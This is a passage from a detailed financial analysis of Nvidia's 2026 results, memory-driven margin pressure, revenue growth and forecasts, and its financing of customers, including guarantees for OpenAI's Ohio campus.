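Some of the newer commitments cover things other than memory. In October 2026 Nvidia announced deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reports that the extra capacity will become available from 2027 through 2028. In a November release, reprinted in Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), Nvidia also announced agreements with Kinsus for substrates and expanded work with TSMC on wafers and with Foxconn on manufacturing.

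These deals reserve supply for Nvidia. A supplier that doubts whether demand will last may not build a new factory unless a customer commits to buying its output. Once the factory is built, that customer gets the output, and rival chip designers have to find other suppliers. A single missing part can also delay a whole system, since a rack worth millions of dollars can't ship without its memory, even if the GPUs are ready.

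If components cost Nvidia 28.5 cents per dollar of revenue, $390 billion of commitments would support about $1.4 trillion of sales, or three years' worth at the October 2026 rate. The comparison is rough because some commitments reserve factory capacity instead of buying finished parts.

The timing of the purchases matters as much as their total. Kress said in November that the supply agreements run through the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. Spread evenly over the roughly four years to the end of 2030, $390 billion would be about $23 billion a quarter, less than Nvidia's current quarterly cost of revenue. Purchases concentrated in 2027 and 2028 would be much harder to absorb if sales fell.

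### What Nvidia could lose if demand fell

Nvidia mostly doesn't report its commitments to buy parts as costs or debts until the parts arrive. But if it expects a loss on those commitments, it has to record the loss immediately, as it did with the H20. The table below shows how losses of different sizes would have changed the results for the October 2026 quarter.

| Share of commitments lost | Charge ($ billion) | Gross margin after the charge |
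|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.8% |
| 1% | 3.9 | 71% |
| 5% | 19.5 | 58% |
| 10% | 39.0 | 41% |
| 20% | 78.0 | 7% |

A loss of just over 1% would match the H20 charge in dollars. Nvidia has also taken such a charge after an ordinary fall in demand. When sales of gaming chips dropped in the quarter to July 2022, it recorded about $1.3 billion of inventory-related charges on revenue of $6.7 billion, and its gross margin fell from 65.5% a quarter earlier to 43.5%.

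Nvidia would probably recover some of the value of what it couldn't use. It first expected the H20 charge to reach $5.5 billion, but the final charge was lower because it could reuse some of the materials. Memory is also more adaptable than a chip designed for a single country, so Nvidia could use some parts in other products. A supplier might also agree to deliver later to keep a large customer.

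Those options would be least valuable if AI spending collapsed, which is when Nvidia would need them most. AI data centers are a major cause of the memory shortage, so a collapse would probably lower memory prices too. Nvidia would then hold contracts for parts it didn't need while other buyers could get them cheaply elsewhere. The size of the loss would depend on whether its contracts fix the price, the quantity or both.

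### A passing product change or a lasting shift of profit

New products often have low margins at first because fewer chips work, factories discard more material, and testing takes longer. Nvidia's margin, excluding the H20 charge, rose from about 71% in April 2025 to about 75% in January 2026 as Blackwell production matured. If Vera Rubin follows the same pattern, the margin could recover during 2027.

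Vera Rubin probably doesn't explain the whole decline, though. In the October 2026 quarter, Vera Rubin racks brought in about $20 billion, and Nvidia's total margin slipped only 0.2 percentage points from July. If Nvidia's other products still had a 75.0% margin, Vera Rubin's must have been about 74%. Even if Nvidia sold only Vera Rubin racks in the January quarter, a 74% margin would not bring the average down to 71.5%.

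Vera Rubin's margin might have been lower if margins on the other products had improved. If those products earned 76% in October, Vera Rubin would have earned about 69%, and its share of revenue would have to rise from 17% to roughly two-thirds in one quarter to produce January's forecast margin. Higher costs across Nvidia's products are a more likely explanation than such a steep rise, and memory is the obvious candidate.

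The shortage has made the memory maker Micron much more profitable. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron's revenue reached $54.2 billion in its latest fiscal quarter, almost five times the year-earlier figure, and that rising prices lifted its gross margin to 87%. A year earlier the margin was about 45%. Morales (2026), in *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*, gives 86.25% for the latest quarter, possibly because that figure is GAAP rather than adjusted.

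| Micron ($ billion) | Year-earlier quarter | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.3 | 54.2 |
| Cost of goods sold (derived) | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Gross profit (derived) | 5.1 | 47.2 |
| Gross margin | 45% | 87% |

Micron's revenue rose by $43 billion while its costs rose by less than $1 billion. It can't have made close to five times as much memory for nearly the same cost, so almost all of the increase must have come from higher prices. Micron now keeps a larger share of each dollar of sales than Nvidia does.

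Most of Micron's revenue came from customers other than Nvidia. Nvidia's entire cost of revenue in the October quarter, including wafers, packaging and assembly, was only a little over half of Micron's revenue. Micron also sells to makers of phones, PCs and servers, and is one of Nvidia's three memory suppliers. SK Hynix has historically sold Nvidia more high-bandwidth memory than Micron has, so its profits would be a more direct measure of what Nvidia pays.

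The forecast fall in margin would cost Nvidia about $4.3 billion a quarter, roughly a tenth of the increase in Micron's quarterly gross profit. Nvidia still has enough pricing power to pass much of its higher costs on to customers.

The shortage seems likely to outlast the launch of Vera Rubin. Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028 and cannot yet say when it will catch up with demand. Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, reports that buyers have already committed to most of Micron's 2027 supply and that market trackers expect prices to keep rising into that year. Micron benefits from such forecasts because customers who fear a shortage are more likely to sign long contracts.

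Evidence from a memory buyer is a little more encouraging. HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said in August that the company expected its input costs to keep rising in fiscal 2027, but more slowly than in fiscal 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *HP Expects ‘Slower Rate’ Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*). Slower increases would give Nvidia time to adjust its prices, but would not reverse the increases it has already absorbed.

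Memory makers have rarely kept profits like these for long. In fiscal 2023, Micron's cost of goods exceeded its revenue because the industry had produced too much memory. High prices now encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which could eventually lead to another glut. A permanent shift of profit from Nvidia to its suppliers is therefore unlikely, but one lasting through 2027 and into 2028 is quite possible.

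Nvidia's contracts could prolong the effect, because any fixed prices it agreed to during the shortage would keep its costs high after market prices fell. Its revised pricing strategy for the fiscal year beginning in February 2027 could shorten the effect. The January quarter may include the higher memory costs without the full benefit of the new prices, so the margin could begin to recover in the April quarter even while memory remains expensive.

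## How the growth rate compares with earlier quarters

Nvidia's growth of 103% in the year to October 2026 was well below its record, set in the quarter to January 2024, when revenue was 265% higher than a year earlier. In dollars, however, the latest increase was $58.8 billion, about three times the largest year-on-year increase in any quarter before October 2025.

### Growth since early 2023

The revenue figures below come from Nvidia's quarterly releases, and the other columns follow from them. Every quarter had 13 weeks.

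| Quarter to | Revenue ($ billion) | Sequential growth | Year-on-year growth | Increase on a year earlier ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 7.2 | 19% | −13% | −1.1 |
| July 2023 | 13.5 | 88% | 101% | 6.8 |
| October 2023 | 18.1 | 34% | 206% | 12.2 |
| January 2024 | 22.1 | 22% | 265% | 16.1 |
| April 2024 | 26.0 | 18% | 262% | 18.9 |
| July 2024 | 30.0 | 15% | 122% | 16.5 |
| October 2024 | 35.1 | 17% | 94% | 17.0 |
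| January 2025 | 39.3 | 12% | 78% | 17.2 |
| April 2025 | 44.1 | 12% | 69% | 18.0 |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 6% | 56% | 16.7 |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 22% | 62% | 21.9 |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 20% | 73% | 28.8 |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 20% | 85% | 37.5 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 18% | 106% | 49.5 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 20% | 103% | 58.8 |

### The rush after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Nvidia's revenue had fallen from $8.3 billion in the April 2022 quarter to $5.9 billion in the October quarter, mainly because sales of gaming chips had dropped. Orders for AI chips then rose so quickly that revenue went from $7.2 billion in the April 2023 quarter to $13.5 billion in the July quarter. Nearly all of that increase came from Data Center revenue, which grew from $4.3 billion to $10.3 billion.

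The slump made the later growth percentages larger. Revenue in the January 2024 quarter was $22.1 billion, which was 265% above the $6.1 billion of a year earlier but 167% above the $8.3 billion of the April 2022 quarter, before the slump.

In *Nvidia earnings predictably outstanding results; strong forward guidance*, its report on the October 2023 quarter, Morningstar described the timing and size of future growth in AI chips as unclear, especially after new US limits on sales to China. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has grown more than sixfold since that quarter.

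### Slower growth in 2024 and 2025

Year-on-year growth fell from 265% in the quarter ending January 2024 to 56% in the quarter ending July 2025, mostly because the base was larger. The dollar increase stayed between $16 billion and $19 billion in all seven quarters. Revenue rose by $16.1 billion from a base of $6.1 billion in the first quarter of that period, and by $16.7 billion from a base of $30.0 billion in the last.

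Nvidia's quarter-to-quarter growth also slowed, from 22% in the quarter ending January 2024 to 6% in the quarter ending July 2025, partly because of the change from Hopper to Blackwell. Nvidia had trouble making the first Blackwell chips, and some customers presumably waited for Blackwell instead of buying Hopper.

The July 2025 low in growth was also due in large part to export rules, which had just cut off most of Nvidia's H20 chip sales in China. Revenue from direct customers headquartered in China fell by $5.7 billion that quarter. Revenue from all other direct customers rose 24%, from $34.4 billion to $42.8 billion, while total revenue rose 6%. Headquarters are a rough guide to where chips end up, but a gap this wide suggests demand outside China was already growing quickly.

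### The acceleration of 2026

Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth jumped to 22% in the October 2025 quarter and has stayed close to 20% since. Nvidia said in its commentary on that quarter's results that Blackwell Ultra, the faster version of Blackwell, had become its leading product with every type of data center customer. The changeover that had slowed sales was largely over by then.

Year-on-year growth kept climbing for another three quarters, from 62% to 106%, which can look like a business speeding up throughout 2026. The quarterly rates show a single step up in October 2025 followed by steady growth. The annual rate lagged because it combines four quarters, and each new quarter of about 20% growth replaced a slower one from the year before:

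new annual ratio = old annual ratio × (latest quarterly ratio ÷ quarterly ratio a year earlier)

July 2026: 1.85 × (1.179 ÷ 1.061) = 2.06

October 2026: 2.06 × (1.204 ÷ 1.220) = 2.03

In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia's sequential growth was the slowest of the past five quarters (18%), but its year-on-year growth rose the most, from 85% to 106%. This was mostly because the comparison quarter, July 2025, was weak. In the October 2026 quarter, sequential growth rose to 20%, but year-on-year growth slipped to 103% because sequential growth had been higher, at 22%, in the October 2025 quarter.

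Lost sales in China distort the 2026 figures too. Revenue from direct customers headquartered outside China grew 124% in the year to April 2026 and 107% in the year to July 2026. On that measure, growth was already slowing while the headline rate rose from 85% to 106%.

Jensen Huang attributed much of the rising demand to AI agents. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports his estimate that an agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user, depending on the task. Huang has a commercial interest in this claim because Nvidia sells the chips, and the estimate is uncertain, as its wide range shows. Still, if agents use more computing than people do, demand could grow faster than the number of people using AI.

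### How long revenue takes to double

A doubling time converts a growth rate into the number of months that revenue would need to double if the rate stayed the same. Nvidia's revenue grew 2.032-fold in the 12 months to October 2026, so:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.032 = 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.709 = 11.7 months

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The doubling time depends on the period chosen. Growth in the October 2026 quarter alone implies 11.2 months, and growth in the July quarter implies 12.6 months. The doubling time was 6.4 months at the record growth rate of January 2024 and 18.8 months at the low of July 2025.

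Past doubling times are easier to interpret because calculating them involves no assumption about the future. The table works backward from $57.0 billion to show how long each doubling took if revenue rose evenly between one quarter and the next.

| Quarterly revenue rose from | To | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| $7.1 billion | $14.3 billion | 4 months |
| $14.3 billion | $28.5 billion | 10 months |
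| $28.5 billion | $57.0 billion | 16 months |
| $57.0 billion | $114.0 billion | 12 months |

The latest doubling was quicker than the one before it, even though Nvidia and its suppliers had to add twice as much revenue. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger, so this acceleration is the most unusual feature of Nvidia's recent growth. Part of it is due to lost H20 sales in China, which lengthened the previous doubling.

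### The January 2027 forecast and its extra week

Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 was above the $125.1 billion that analysts expected. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, said this meant yearly growth of about 90%, slower than in the previous quarter. The quarter has 14 weeks, compared with 13 in both the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. At the same weekly rate, revenue for a 13-week quarter would be $120.7 billion.

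| | Bottom of range | Midpoint | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 14 weeks ($ billion) | 126.1 | 130.0 | 133.9 |
| Year-on-year growth | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Sequential growth | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Revenue scaled to 13 weeks ($ billion) | 117.1 | 120.7 | 124.3 |
| Year-on-year growth, scaled | 72% | 77% | 83% |
| Sequential growth, scaled | 1% | 4% | 7% |

Nvidia's guidance for the previous four quarters implied sequential growth of 11% to 14%. The new forecast looks normal by comparison before scaling and much weaker after it, so whether Nvidia is forecasting a sharp slowdown depends on how one week is treated.

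Scaling by weeks assumes that sales rise in proportion to the number of weeks in a quarter. That works for Nvidia if its sales are limited by the output of factories that run continuously. For example, assembly plants that can finish 100 racks a week would finish 1,300 in 13 weeks and 1,400 in 14.

The result is different if memory is the scarce item and Nvidia's contracts set how much it receives each quarter. With enough memory for 1,300 racks, Nvidia ships 1,300 racks whether the quarter has 13 weeks or 14. Dividing by the number of weeks would then show a 7% fall in weekly sales in the longer quarter, although supply had not changed. In that case the unscaled 12% is the better measure of growth.

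Nvidia depends on both kinds of supplier, so the underlying growth in its forecast is probably between 4% and 12%. A quarter that ends a week later also gives customers another week to accept systems that would otherwise have counted in the next quarter. If many racks arrive in the final days, the extra week could add more than a fourteenth of the quarter's revenue.

Nvidia's habit of beating its guidance matters more than the choice of method. Revenue would have to reach $136.3 billion to double from January 2026, which is 4.8% above the midpoint of its guidance. Nvidia beat the midpoint by about that much or more in each of the past five quarters. But its range this time is plus or minus 3%, up from 2% in the previous four quarters, so it seems less sure of the outcome than usual.

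The extra week will also affect later comparisons. If weekly sales stayed flat after January, revenue in the April 2027 quarter would fall by 7% because that quarter returns to 13 weeks.

### The forecast for fiscal 2028

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028. Huang said the company had never before given guidance a year in advance. Analysts had expected revenue of about $570 billion, or growth of 44%. Gerut estimated that Nvidia's forecast implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion.

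In November Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75%, and it attributed the change to rising demand and more support from its suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). The percentage applies to a larger base than in August, because fiscal 2027 is turning out better than Nvidia had forecast:

fiscal 2027 revenue = $81.6 billion + $96.2 billion + $115.8 billion + $130.0 billion = $423.6 billion

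fiscal 2028 revenue = $423.6 billion × 1.75 = $741 billion

The new forecast is therefore $40 billion to $50 billion above the one in August. Roughly half of the difference comes from the higher growth rate and half from the larger base.

| Fiscal year to | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth | Increase ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 60.9 | 126% | 33.9 |
| January 2025 | 130.5 | 114% | 69.6 |
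| January 2026 | 215.9 | 65% | 85.4 |
| January 2027 (with guidance) | 423.6 | 96% | 207.7 |
| January 2028 (forecast) | 741 | 75% | 318 |

Growth of 75% would be a slowdown, though the increase in dollars would be another record. Revenue per week would rise slightly faster, by 78%, because fiscal 2028 has 52 weeks and fiscal 2027 has 53.

Some of that growth requires no further increase in quarterly sales. If every quarter of fiscal 2028 matched the scaled January 2027 figure of $120.7 billion, annual revenue would rise 14%, because sales in early fiscal 2027 were so much lower. To reach $741 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 18% a quarter from that level, reaching $142 billion in the April 2027 quarter and $233 billion in the January 2028 quarter. Starting from the unscaled $130 billion, about 15% a quarter would be enough. Both rates are below the past year's 19.4% average but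 well above the growth Nvidia has forecast for the January 2027 quarter.

Gross profit may grow a little more slowly than revenue. Eastmoney reports that Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, up from January's low but below the roughly 74% implied for fiscal 2027. With a margin of 72.5%, gross profit would rise by about 72%.

### The case for 75%

Nvidia's main argument is that supply limits its growth. Colette Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling, and Huang said that demand was "much greater than 70%", according to Gerut. If customers still want twice as much in fiscal 2028 as Nvidia sells in fiscal 2027, they want about $847 billion of equipment. Demand could then be an eighth lower than they planned and Nvidia would still meet its forecast.

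*Wall Street Wanted 45% Growth From Nvidia* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, who expected demand to last through 2027 and probably well into 2028. Cloud companies' order books fit that view. According to Kress, as reported by Eastmoney, these companies' backlog of signed but undelivered business had grown from $2.0 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months, and revenue growth at the largest clouds had sped up for six quarters in a row. A backlog is stronger evidence than a forecast because customers have signed contracts, though it still depends on those customers being able to pay.

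Nvidia also appears to have ordered enough parts. At a gross margin of 72.5%, the goods it plans to sell in fiscal 2028 would cost it about $204 billion, a little over half of its supply commitments. Suppliers would therefore have to deliver a large part of the committed supply early.

Nvidia's earlier forecast of $500 billion in Blackwell and Rubin revenue for 2025 and 2026 has held up well. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described it as spending over the next 14 months, but the total included chips that Nvidia had already sold. Data Center revenue in the seven quarters to October 2026 was about $466 billion, and guidance for the January quarter implies about $120 billion more. Nvidia should therefore pass $500 billion even excluding sales of older chips.

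Kress repeated the 75% forecast on 1 December, after the board reinstated Huang as chief executive. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that she still saw more demand than supply, despite new export controls.

### The case against it

Ehsan points out that nobody outside Nvidia can verify demand that the company can't meet. Investors can check revenue after Nvidia reports it, but they have to rely on the company's word about its waiting list.

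Shortages also encourage customers to order more than they need. A cloud company that wants 100 racks and expects to get 70% of its order might ask for 143. If every customer did this, Nvidia would see 43% more demand than existed, and much of the excess would disappear once supply improved. Large buyers that share their construction plans with Nvidia have less room to exaggerate, and Nvidia gives priority to customers whose buildings and funding are ready. Both practices reduce over-ordering, but Nvidia has not published anything that shows by how much.

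Limited supply is an argument for the forecast but also a risk to it. Nvidia needs memory makers, TSMC and dozens of smaller firms to increase their output together, and its customers need electricity and finished buildings. According to Eastmoney, Kress said the forecast accounted for whether data centers would be ready and whether customers could raise the money. She gave no figures for either.

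Nvidia also had a strong reason to sound confident in November. It raised the forecast five days after Huang resigned, when its shares had fallen by more than 36% in a month, according to Oreskovic. The forecast could still be right, and missing such a public target would hurt the company. But fiscal 2028 had not yet begun, so any such harm was more than a year away.

The forecast is plausible for the first half of fiscal 2028, when Nvidia can draw on existing orders and parts it has reserved. It is much less certain for the second half, when the steady path described above would bring in $431 billion in revenue, more than Nvidia expects for all of fiscal 2027.

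### Rivals' growth

When the doubling began in late 2025, Broadcom's AI chip revenue was growing faster than Nvidia's. Broadcom designs custom AI chips with Google and other large companies. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, was growing more slowly than Nvidia.

| Company and business | Quarter to | Revenue ($ billion) | Year-on-year growth | Increase ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Data Center | October 2025 | 51.2 | 66% | 20.4 |
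| Broadcom, AI chips | Early November 2025 | 6.5 | 74% | 2.8 |
| AMD, data center | September 2025 | 4.3 | 22% | 0.8 |

AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors and Nvidia's includes networking, but the dollar amounts are so far apart that this difference hardly matters. Nvidia added more than seven times as much revenue as Broadcom over the year, although it grew by a smaller percentage.

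For the following quarter, Broadcom forecast that its AI chip revenue would double to $8.2 billion, while Nvidia's Data Center revenue grew 75%. Rapid growth at both companies suggests that the whole market was expanding and Nvidia was not simply taking sales from competitors. A small rival can gain market share for years while its revenue falls further behind Nvidia's in dollars.

### Cisco in 1999 and 2000

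Cisco, which sold much of the equipment behind the early internet, is the usual example of how such growth can end. Its revenue rose 43% in the fiscal year to July 1999 and 56% the following year. Parts were scarce in 2000, so Cisco committed in advance to buying large quantities, and some customers ordered more than they needed. Many of those customers were young telecom companies that relied on outside funding.

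| Cisco's quarter to | Revenue ($ billion) | Sequential growth | Year-on-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | 6.5 | 14% | 66% |
| January 2001 | 6.8 | 4% | 55% |
| April 2001 | 4.7 | −30% | −4% |

In the last quarter before the collapse, Cisco's revenue was still 55% higher than a year earlier. Growth from one quarter to the next was a better warning sign, falling from 14% to 4%. In the April 2001 quarter Cisco also took a charge of about $2.2 billion for inventory and parts it could no longer use.

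Nvidia's scaled guidance for January 2027 also implies sequential growth of 4%. But Cisco's 4% was an actual result, and Nvidia usually beats its forecasts by 5% or more. Nvidia's customers also include several of the most profitable companies in the world, which could keep buying for longer than the telecom companies did.

A 30% fall, as steep as Cisco's, would take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from $115.8 billion to about $81 billion, roughly its level in the April 2026 quarter. That would undo only six months of sales growth. Losses on its supply commitments would be the larger danger.

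## How far Nvidia finances its own sales, and the accounting inquiry

Nvidia finances some of the companies that buy its chips. At the end of October 2026 it had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. Almost 90% of that was for a campus in Ohio that was still under construction, so the guarantees can't explain much of the past year's growth. Nvidia's purchases of shares in AI companies are a more plausible source of extra sales.

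### Four kinds of support

When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, it pays cash immediately and owns part of the company. The customer can usually spend the money on whatever it likes, and Nvidia loses money if the shares fall in value.

When Nvidia guarantees a customer's debt or rent, it pays nothing at first but promises to pay if the customer doesn't. That promise persuades a lender or landlord to deal with a customer it might otherwise have refused.

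Nvidia also rents computing capacity from companies that have bought its chips. A neocloud with a signed contract from Nvidia can show a bank that it will have income, which makes borrowing easier.

Finally, Nvidia supports some customers by giving them longer to pay. Payment is generally due shortly after delivery, according to Nvidia's 10-Q for July 2026. But Nvidia gives between 90 days and a year to some customers that are building large data centers and have investment-grade credit (rating agencies consider them unlikely to default).

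| Support | When Nvidia loses money | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares | The shares fall in value | $93.9 billion held (July 2026) |
| Guarantees | A partner defaults | $118 billion at most (October 2026) |
| Cloud and lease commitments | Nvidia can't use the capacity or pass it on | $102 billion (October 2026) |
| Time to pay | A customer doesn't pay its bill | $81.0 billion owed (October 2026) |

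Each amount in the table includes more than Nvidia's support for its customers. Its shareholdings include stakes in companies such as Intel, and most of the money customers owe is ordinary billing. The guarantee figure is the most Nvidia could have to pay, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that it had paid nothing by that date.

The cloud and lease commitments are the least clear in what they cover. They rose from $74 billion in July to $102 billion in October. In July Nvidia had $29 billion of cloud agreements for its own research, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier according to Hudson Labs, and $25 billion of future leases, mainly for its own engineering work. It also had at least $27 billion of agreements with AI clouds. These amounts add up to at least $81 billion, so the published total of $74 billion must leave some of them out.

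Some leases are clearly for customers. In August, Colette Kress said that Nvidia had signed data center leases of about 15 years and expected to reassign them to other companies, as quoted by Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics industry. Nvidia owes the rent on each lease until another company takes it over.

Published totals for this support vary widely because they count different things. Lee (2026) gets $301 billion in *엔비디아 3분기 실적 1,158억 달러, 외상은 왜 더 빨리 늘었나* by adding unpaid bills, guarantees, and cloud and lease commitments. Tunguz (2026) reached $581 billion in August, but nearly half of that was supply commitments, which support Nvidia's suppliers rather than its customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counts only support for newer cloud companies. None of these totals is an estimate of Nvidia's likely losses.

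### The OpenAI project in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Ohio, which the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI. The campus will have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI will lease it for 20 years and, with limited exceptions, fill it only with Nvidia equipment.

SB Energy has to pay for buildings and power lines years before the rent covers their cost. A lender has to judge whether OpenAI will still be paying that rent in the 2040s. With the guarantee, the lender can rely partly on Nvidia's credit. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that the guarantee covers construction, power purchases and transmission, and that Nvidia will pay at most $105 billion in total.

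Jensen Huang's estimate of about $30 billion of revenue per gigawatt for Grace Blackwell gives a rough idea of what Nvidia gets in return. The gross margin here is the middle of Nvidia's forecast range for fiscal 2028:

revenue from equipping the campus = 4.25 × $30 billion = $127.5 billion

gross profit at a 72.5% margin = $92.4 billion

If OpenAI bought or rented all of that equipment and then defaulted so badly that Nvidia owed the full $105 billion, Nvidia would lose about $13 billion on the project. If newer systems brought in $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would make $18 billion even after the same default. These figures exclude operating expenses, tax and the cost of replacing the chips later.

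A full payout is unlikely even if OpenAI fails, because another tenant could rent the buildings. If that tenant paid 70% of the old rent, the loss would be about 30% of what OpenAI still owed. The maximum payout falls as OpenAI makes its lease payments. If it fell evenly over 20 years, it would be $79 billion after five years. The guarantee takes effect in stages as construction proceeds, so the amount at risk should rise for several years before it declines.

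A chip seller might therefore take a risk that a bank would refuse. A bank that lends $100 might earn a few dollars a year in interest, while Nvidia earns more than $70 of gross profit on $100 of equipment. If Nvidia would otherwise have lost the whole order, even a 50% chance of paying the full $105 billion would cost it $52.5 billion on average, well below the gross profit. If OpenAI would have bought the same equipment anyway, Nvidia has taken on the risk only to keep rival chips off the campus.

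*Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) says Kress reportedly cut Nvidia's guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion.

Nvidia signed the guarantee in August 2026, after the quarter to October had begun. The Ohio campus therefore matters for sales in later years and contributed little, if anything, to the $115.8 billion.

### The circular financing argument

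Critics call Nvidia's support for its customers "circular financing", because money that leaves Nvidia can come back to it as revenue. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nvidia gives financial support to some of the companies that buy its products.
2. Those companies spend at least part of the money on Nvidia hardware.
3. Without the support, they would buy less of it.
4. Some of Nvidia's revenue therefore doesn't come from independent demand.

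*Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette Kress in the spotlight* (Estrada, 2026) quotes Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, who says Nvidia's financial support for its customers makes it harder to tell how much demand would exist without it. This could be true even if nobody did anything improper.

Nobody disputes that Nvidia supports some of its buyers. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. It had promised to invest another $25 billion in AI developers, companies that finance data centers, and other private firms, most of it by January 2027.

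Guarantees were small for most of that time. They stood at $3.5 billion in both January and July 2026, and Nvidia's partners had set aside $0.7 billion to cover part of any loss. The total jumped to $108.5 billion with the Ohio deal and then rose to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Most of these guarantees came too late to explain the past year's sales.

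It is harder to show how much of the money returned to Nvidia. An AI developer can spend an investment on salaries or on renting Google's chips. A neocloud probably spends much more of an investment on GPUs, and can also borrow against them. If it borrows $3 for every $1 from Nvidia, that $1 could lead to more than $1 of Nvidia hardware purchases.

The table shows several possibilities for the six months to July 2026, when revenue was $177.8 billion, 96% more than a year earlier. It excludes the supported sales from both years.

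| Nvidia sales per $1 of shares it bought | Supported sales, six months to July 2026 ($ billion) | Growth without them |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 96% |
| $0.25 | 10.6 | 85% |
| $0.50 | 21.2 | 74% |
| $1.00 | 42.4 | 51% |
| $2.00 | 84.8 | 5% |

The last row is almost certainly too high. It would require every company Nvidia invested in to be a customer, to spend the money within months, and to borrow heavily as well. But the middle rows are not absurd and would change the growth rate a lot.

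Those rows also assume that Nvidia would have lost every supported sale, which is the weakest part of the argument while chips are scarce. If customers want 1,500 racks and Nvidia can deliver only 1,000, withdrawing its support would reduce revenue only if more than 500 of the orders depended on it. If 600 did, Nvidia would sell 900 racks, 10% fewer.

So support probably changed who received Nvidia's equipment more than how much it sold, though outsiders can't confirm that without seeing the waiting list.

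Spending by the largest cloud companies is better evidence of independent demand. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue rose 71% over the year, and most of those customers can pay with profits from their other businesses. But their demand isn't entirely independent of Nvidia's financing, since they rent computing capacity to AI developers in which Nvidia invests. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Kress expected AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. A quarter of the revenue Nvidia now forecasts for fiscal 2028 would be about $185 billion. If those labs could no longer raise money, Nvidia would lose sales in both Hyperscale and ACIE.

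### Nvidia's reply and the November conditions

Kress told analysts in August that the investments would earn excellent returns and that "our risk is limited", Fortune reports. She argued that independent investors still put their own money into the deals, and that if one partner changes its plans, others can use the same hardware. Huang was less cautious in October, calling demand from neoclouds "off the charts" (Dina, 2026, *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’*).

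The point about independent investors is only partly convincing. In its deals with neoclouds, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum share of a data center's capacity and receives part of the rental income above that level. If the minimum is 40% and other customers rent 70% of the capacity, Nvidia pays nothing and earns a share of the rent on the 30% above the minimum. If they rent only 25%, it pays for the missing 15%. Fortune notes that this promise is what satisfies the banks, which means they are judging Nvidia's credit at least as much as the neocloud's prospects.

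If a single neocloud partner went bankrupt during a shortage, its GPUs could easily be reused because other companies would want them. In a general slump, many partners would fail together, and Nvidia would be looking for tenants when demand for the space was low.

In August Nvidia described financing platforms that it hopes will raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. The platforms would weaken the argument that Nvidia finances its own sales if those investors bore the losses themselves, but would hardly affect it if Nvidia guaranteed their returns.

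In November Kress set out conditions that Nvidia had not published before. Nvidia's support applies only once a project's financing, land, power and computing purchases are under way, and if the project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. Technopolis News applies these conditions to the OpenAI guarantee, though Kress may have meant them mainly for neoclouds. She said they clarified existing terms and did not change policy.

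The conditions protect Nvidia from paying for a campus that nobody finishes, but not from a tenant that moves in, installs its racks and runs out of money five years later, which is the larger risk in a 20-year lease.

Kress also said Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" about future support. Estrada cites reports that she had already questioned in the spring how Nvidia chose the borrowers it backed and how it valued the guarantees.

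### When a sale counts as revenue

US accounting rules let a company record revenue when its customer takes control of the goods. Legal title, physical possession and the customer's acceptance are signs of control. The seller must also think it probable that the customer will pay, but it doesn't have to wait for the money. If Nvidia delivered a rack on 24 October 2026 and gave the buyer 90 days to pay, the sale would count in the October quarter, but the cash might not arrive until late January.

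When a customer has more than a year to pay, the seller generally has to treat part of the price as interest on a loan. Nvidia's longest published terms are one year, so it can normally count the whole price as revenue.

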